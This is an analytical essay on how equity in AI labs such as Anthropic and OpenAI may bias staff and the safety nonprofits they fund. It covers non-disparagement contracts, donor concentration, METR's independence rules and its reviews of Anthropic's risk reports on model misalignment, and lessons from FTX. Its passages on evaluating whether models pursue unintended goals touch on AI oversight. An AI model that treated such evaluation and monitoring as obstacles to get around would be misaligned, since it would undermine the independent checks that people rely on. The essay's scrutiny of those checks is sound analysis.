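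The calculation depends on money being more useful when AI advances fast. Money may be less useful then, because thousands of other lab shareholders would be rich at the same time and there might be little time left to spend it. If a dollar did half as much good when AI advances fast as when it advances slowly, the lab shares would do 20% less good than the ordinary investments.

An employer's shares are also a poor version of this hedge. If Anthropic stopped work because it had found something frightening, its shares would probably fall just when safety groups most needed money. Anyone with a brokerage account can also now buy shares in Anthropic or a chipmaker. Hedging may be a reason for a charity or an outside donor to own AI stock, but it isn't a reason to work at a lab.

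### When the company controls the shares

A company can also use equity to pressure people whose judgement is sound. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which was often most of what they had earned.

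Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the terms and was embarrassed by them. Piper then published company documents that granted these powers and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

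This evidence that equity can buy silence is much firmer than any evidence about unconscious bias. The contract explicitly tied equity to silence, so we don't need to infer what employees believed. It had force because OpenAI was private. Staff could sell their shares mainly in sales that the company arranged, so even people who had earned their shares years earlier still depended on the company.

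Anthropic's agreements were milder. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. It had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic began removing the terms that June, told people who had signed them that they could say so, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Employees may still face other limits. Carlsmith agreed to get approval for public writing about his work at the company, but he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

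Unvested shares give any employer a weaker hold on its employees. Jacob Coxon gave his up in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after four months and publicly warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that his first shares would have vested two months later. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. Most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, Axios noted, and had presumably received their shares by then.

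### What staff were saying after the listing

Six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

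Anthropic's staff had a large financial stake in the share price at the time of the IPO, and a lock-up limited how much they could sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found that directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day. That was only about 2% of the company, and no more shares would be released until December 15. Most employees could not have sold all their shares before bad news came out.

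Some insiders talked anyway, so equity had not silenced everyone. They spoke anonymously, but they may have done so to protect their jobs or avoid a breach of confidentiality rather than to protect their shares. We also cannot tell from two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, how many other employees had similar fears and kept quiet. To isolate the effect of equity, someone would have to compare people in similar jobs who hold large and small stakes.

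Senior staff, who usually hold the most equity, have also warned of the danger under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. A researcher quoted in another Fortune (2026) article said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that is true, large shareholdings have not stopped people from believing in the danger or talking about it.

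But general warnings seem to cost shareholders little. Anthropic's stock rose by more than a third between November 20 and December 3, the period in which Mills's report came out. Shareholders would lose much more if an employee persuaded the company to withhold a model that was ready to sell. Equity is most likely to distort judgement in arguments of that kind, which mostly happen in private.

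## What happens when AI safety groups depend on lab wealth

When a lab's staff argue in private about whether to withhold a model, outsiders need some way to check who is right. Nonprofits do much of this checking. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

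A rule about dependence on the company may not cover donations from its staff, so an evaluator could take no money from Anthropic and still get most of its budget from employees' Anthropic shares. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, noted that many employees mix socially with the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review the company.

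### How donations could weaken oversight

In early 2026 a critic within effective altruism described how depending on lab wealth could weaken oversight of the labs. The movement made AI safety a priority, which drew its members into AI companies, some of which became extremely valuable. Staff at those companies now donate through advisers and funds that the movement built, and part of the money goes to groups that are supposed to watch the companies. The critic called this a Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a bad outcome that nobody chose but that everyone's separate decisions produce.

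The argument depends on how donors choose what to fund. Employees of the same company read the same internal documents and tend to share friends and advisers. Most of them joined because they found the company's approach reasonable, and anyone who thinks Anthropic should shut down is unlikely to apply. Even if they disagree about a lot, most of them may prefer to fund safety tests over a campaign to close their employer.

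Suppose an evaluation group and a group campaigning for a halt each receive $10 million a year from other donors. Lab employees then give another $20 million a year, 95% of it to the evaluators. The evaluators now have $29 million and the campaigners $11 million, so the evaluators' share of the combined budget has risen from half to nearly three quarters. Most of the new jobs are in evaluation, and young researchers entering the field will pick up the evaluators' methods and assumptions, even though nobody has cut the campaigners' budget or told the evaluators what to write.

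The evaluators also now get about two thirds of their income from lab staff. If they publish a finding that lowers the share price by 20%, they can expect to lose $3.8 million a year, even if every donor approves of their publishing it. Selling the shares early would stop their income from depending on the share price, but it wouldn't address the more familiar worry that a director with a large payroll will hesitate to offend the donors who fund it.

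The critic's main comparison was with drug research. When a company funds the institute that tests its drugs, there is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work. Such funding does seem to matter. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. But drug companies often help design the studies they pay for. A donation from an Anthropic engineer gives the company no such control, so any bias should be weaker.

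### Are donors only funding what they believe in?

An obvious reply is that every movement pays for work its members think useful, and people don't usually call it capture when environmentalists fund environmental groups. The critic answered that funding becomes capture once it makes a group less able to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if the group has no such findings now. This standard is reasonable, but outsiders will struggle to apply it because an evaluator that has found nothing bad looks much like one that would hide bad findings.

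The expected donations look like sincere giving by people with a particular view. Transformer expected little money to go to groups that oppose AI regulation, which would be natural recipients if employees gave only to protect their shares. It also expected little to go to PauseAI US or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. But people who chose to work at a lab are a skewed sample of opinion about labs. A closer comparison would be an environmental movement funded mostly by green-minded employees of oil companies, which would probably do a lot of good work on cleaner drilling but less on ending drilling.

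Still, often no other donor would replace this money. A larger evaluation group may catch problems that a small one would miss, and the campaigners in the example have $1 million more than before. Donations can increase oversight overall while shifting it towards the kinds a lab can accept.

The critic made predictions that people can check in five years. If the worry is right, Anthropic equity will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR will also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money. The critic will concede if non-industry sources supply more than half of the field's funding and its findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

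Donations from lab employees could easily pass 40% of AI safety funding. An informal estimate from around 2024 put that funding at about $400 million a year. Lab employees would have to add about $270 million a year, which is 0.35% of the $76 billion in pledges and matches. If other funding has doubled since then, they would need to give 0.7%. Passing 40% would show only that funding is concentrated, which doesn't by itself make the field dishonest.

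The prediction about METR is no longer a useful test, because METR now refuses donations from lab employees to protect its independence, and may well grow more slowly than its rivals as a result. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be ambiguous too, since donors might think that campaigns achieve less per dollar. A better test would be to compare what the same groups publish about Anthropic and about its competitors, before and after lab money arrives. If the groups that took Anthropic money became less critical of Anthropic but not of its competitors, sincere belief would be a poor explanation.

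Other funders could also make safety groups less dependent on lab money. Several governments now fund AI safety work, as do foundations with no roots in effective altruism. METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, so an evaluator can attract substantial funding from elsewhere. It is much less clear whether these sources can grow as fast as lab fortunes.

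### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

AI safety groups already depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, a funder with links to Anthropic. Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Their spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit. The transfer addresses their personal financial interest, but a charity still gains when Anthropic's shares rise, and outsiders can't tell which groups' grants depend on those shares.

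Karnofsky is the closest personal link between Coefficient and Anthropic. He co-founded Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, ten months before Carlsmith made a similar move. Open Philanthropy had disclosed these relationships for years. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Such disclosures let readers discount the funder's judgement, but grant applicants still have few other funders to approach.

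Elmore has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does not seem to have replied publicly. Its ties to Anthropic could be the reason, but so could a general aversion to controversy or doubt that protests work. People who follow the funder closely have complained that it avoids anything controversial enough to embarrass Moskovitz, including rationality training and research on digital minds, neither of which threatens Anthropic.

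Coefficient has acknowledged that it has too much influence. In October 2025 it called for more AI safety funders, conceding that it held a large share of the field's philanthropic money and asking others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Anthropic employees could do that, but Coefficient also advises outside donors and invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If busy employees accept, the field will have more money, but the same people will choose the grants.

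### Who refuses lab money

METR has tightened its rules as lab fortunes have grown. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an appeal for donations on the EA Forum, that METR would take money from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, provided the total stayed below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had usually been stricter in practice.

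By May, METR had ruled out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" on its page on the donation site Every.org. That wording should also cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. METR therefore made the change before the listing, and its own donation page still had the same rule afterwards. In early December the listing was only two weeks old, so other groups had had little time to rewrite their policies.

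The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. Even so, full independence from these networks is hard to achieve. Transformer disclosed in its article about Anthropic's donors that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Other groups take company money under conditions. Like an auditor, the evaluator Apollo Research charges companies a market price that doesn't depend on the result, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and it refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets most of its income from grants and donations but also accepts funding from large AI companies such as Google, according to *Support us*. The research group FAR.AI discloses its funders, but *We are committed to transparency*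 says confidentiality agreements often prevent the group from discussing its tests of unreleased models. As of March 2026, neither FAR.AI nor MIRI had published a policy on donations from lab staff.

These differences matter to someone who takes a lab job in order to donate. METR is an obvious choice for a donor worried about AI, but it won't take money from lab employees. The donor could resign and give later, because the rule as worded on METR's donation page doesn't mention former employees who still own shares. While they stay in the job, they can fund only groups with looser rules.

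Strict funding rules at one group can also make other groups more dependent on the donors it avoids. METR and the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, long tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of personal ties. One critic observed that they absorbed much of the money other donors gave, which left the remaining groups more reliant on Open Philanthropy. If every evaluator copied METR's present rule, they would all apply to the same few foundations.

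A safety group that bans donations from lab employees can still receive money from lab investors. METR accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the shared standards of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups like METR, for letting donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. Disclosure would be an easy improvement. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so his early stake in Anthropic has not stopped him from backing people who want to slow the company down.

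### How critical has METR been?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what a group with such rules will publish. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

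In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

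About two weeks later, METR again agreed that the risk was low, this time from automated research. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write all this. A sceptic could answer that METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning but twice endorsed its main conclusion, and that the company can tolerate this kind of criticism. But the conclusion may have been right. We also can't attribute METR's frankness to its total ban on money from lab employees, because the critical February review came out before METR is known to have adopted the ban.

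METR refuses donations but still depends on Anthropic in other ways. It needs the company's permission to see anything confidential, and it uses large amounts of free model access from labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

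Money is probably the easiest influence on evaluators to ban, but labs can also influence them through personal ties. One of the evaluators on that assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that METR could still answer "No" on the Forum's checklist, which asks only whether evaluators work for the company at the same time. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare interests from the previous four years. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also shares a research centre with some lab staff.

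People elsewhere in the field still criticize Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes prominent safety figures breaking with the company as it prepared to go public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day it went public, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. But most of the new money can't arrive before spring 2027, so these examples only show how critics behave before then.

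### What carries over from FTX

Effective altruists have depended on a single new fortune before. As a student, Sam Bankman-Fried heard about earning to give from MacAskill. He became a trader, gave away much of his pay, and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which made him a billionaire. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which quickly became a major funder of AI safety. That November FTX could not return its customers' deposits, because it had secretly passed billions of dollars to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days and warned that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

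Some FTX grantees had hired people or signed leases expecting grants that never came. Others had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to give back $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX that year.

FTX also owned a large stake in Anthropic, bought for about $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy estate had to sell the shares in 2024, for about $1.3 billion, to help repay customers and other creditors. By the time of the listing, they would have been worth many times as much.

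The forced repayments are the part least likely to happen again. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain gifts that an insolvent or fraudulent company made before it collapsed. Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, and its employees own the shares they give away. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who has urged donors to give before the windfall arrives, told Transformer that nobody would claw back these donations even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

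An unpaid pledge of shares, however, is worth only what the shares sell for. At the opening price on the first day of trading, a pledge of 100,000 Anthropic shares was worth $11.2 million. Two sessions later it was worth $8.8 million. A group that had hired staff based on the higher figure would have had to find $2.4 million elsewhere. Having thousands of donors gives little protection from such a drop if they all hold the same stock.

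A scandal at Anthropic could also damage the reputation of anyone funded by its shares, just as FTX's collapse embarrassed groups that had done nothing wrong. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators already face attacks for their closeness to effective altruism. One EA Forum commenter warned that opponents could easily portray groups funded from AI wealth as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

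The most troubling parallel with FTX is that groups may be reluctant to question a generous donor. Time magazine reported in 2023 that leaders of effective altruism had heard repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX failed. Some of them went on to work closely with him. Nobody has accused Anthropic's donors of anything similar, and many individual donors have less influence over a charity than one billionaire does. But a group that expects most of next year's budget from a company's staff has an obvious reason to give that company the benefit of the doubt.
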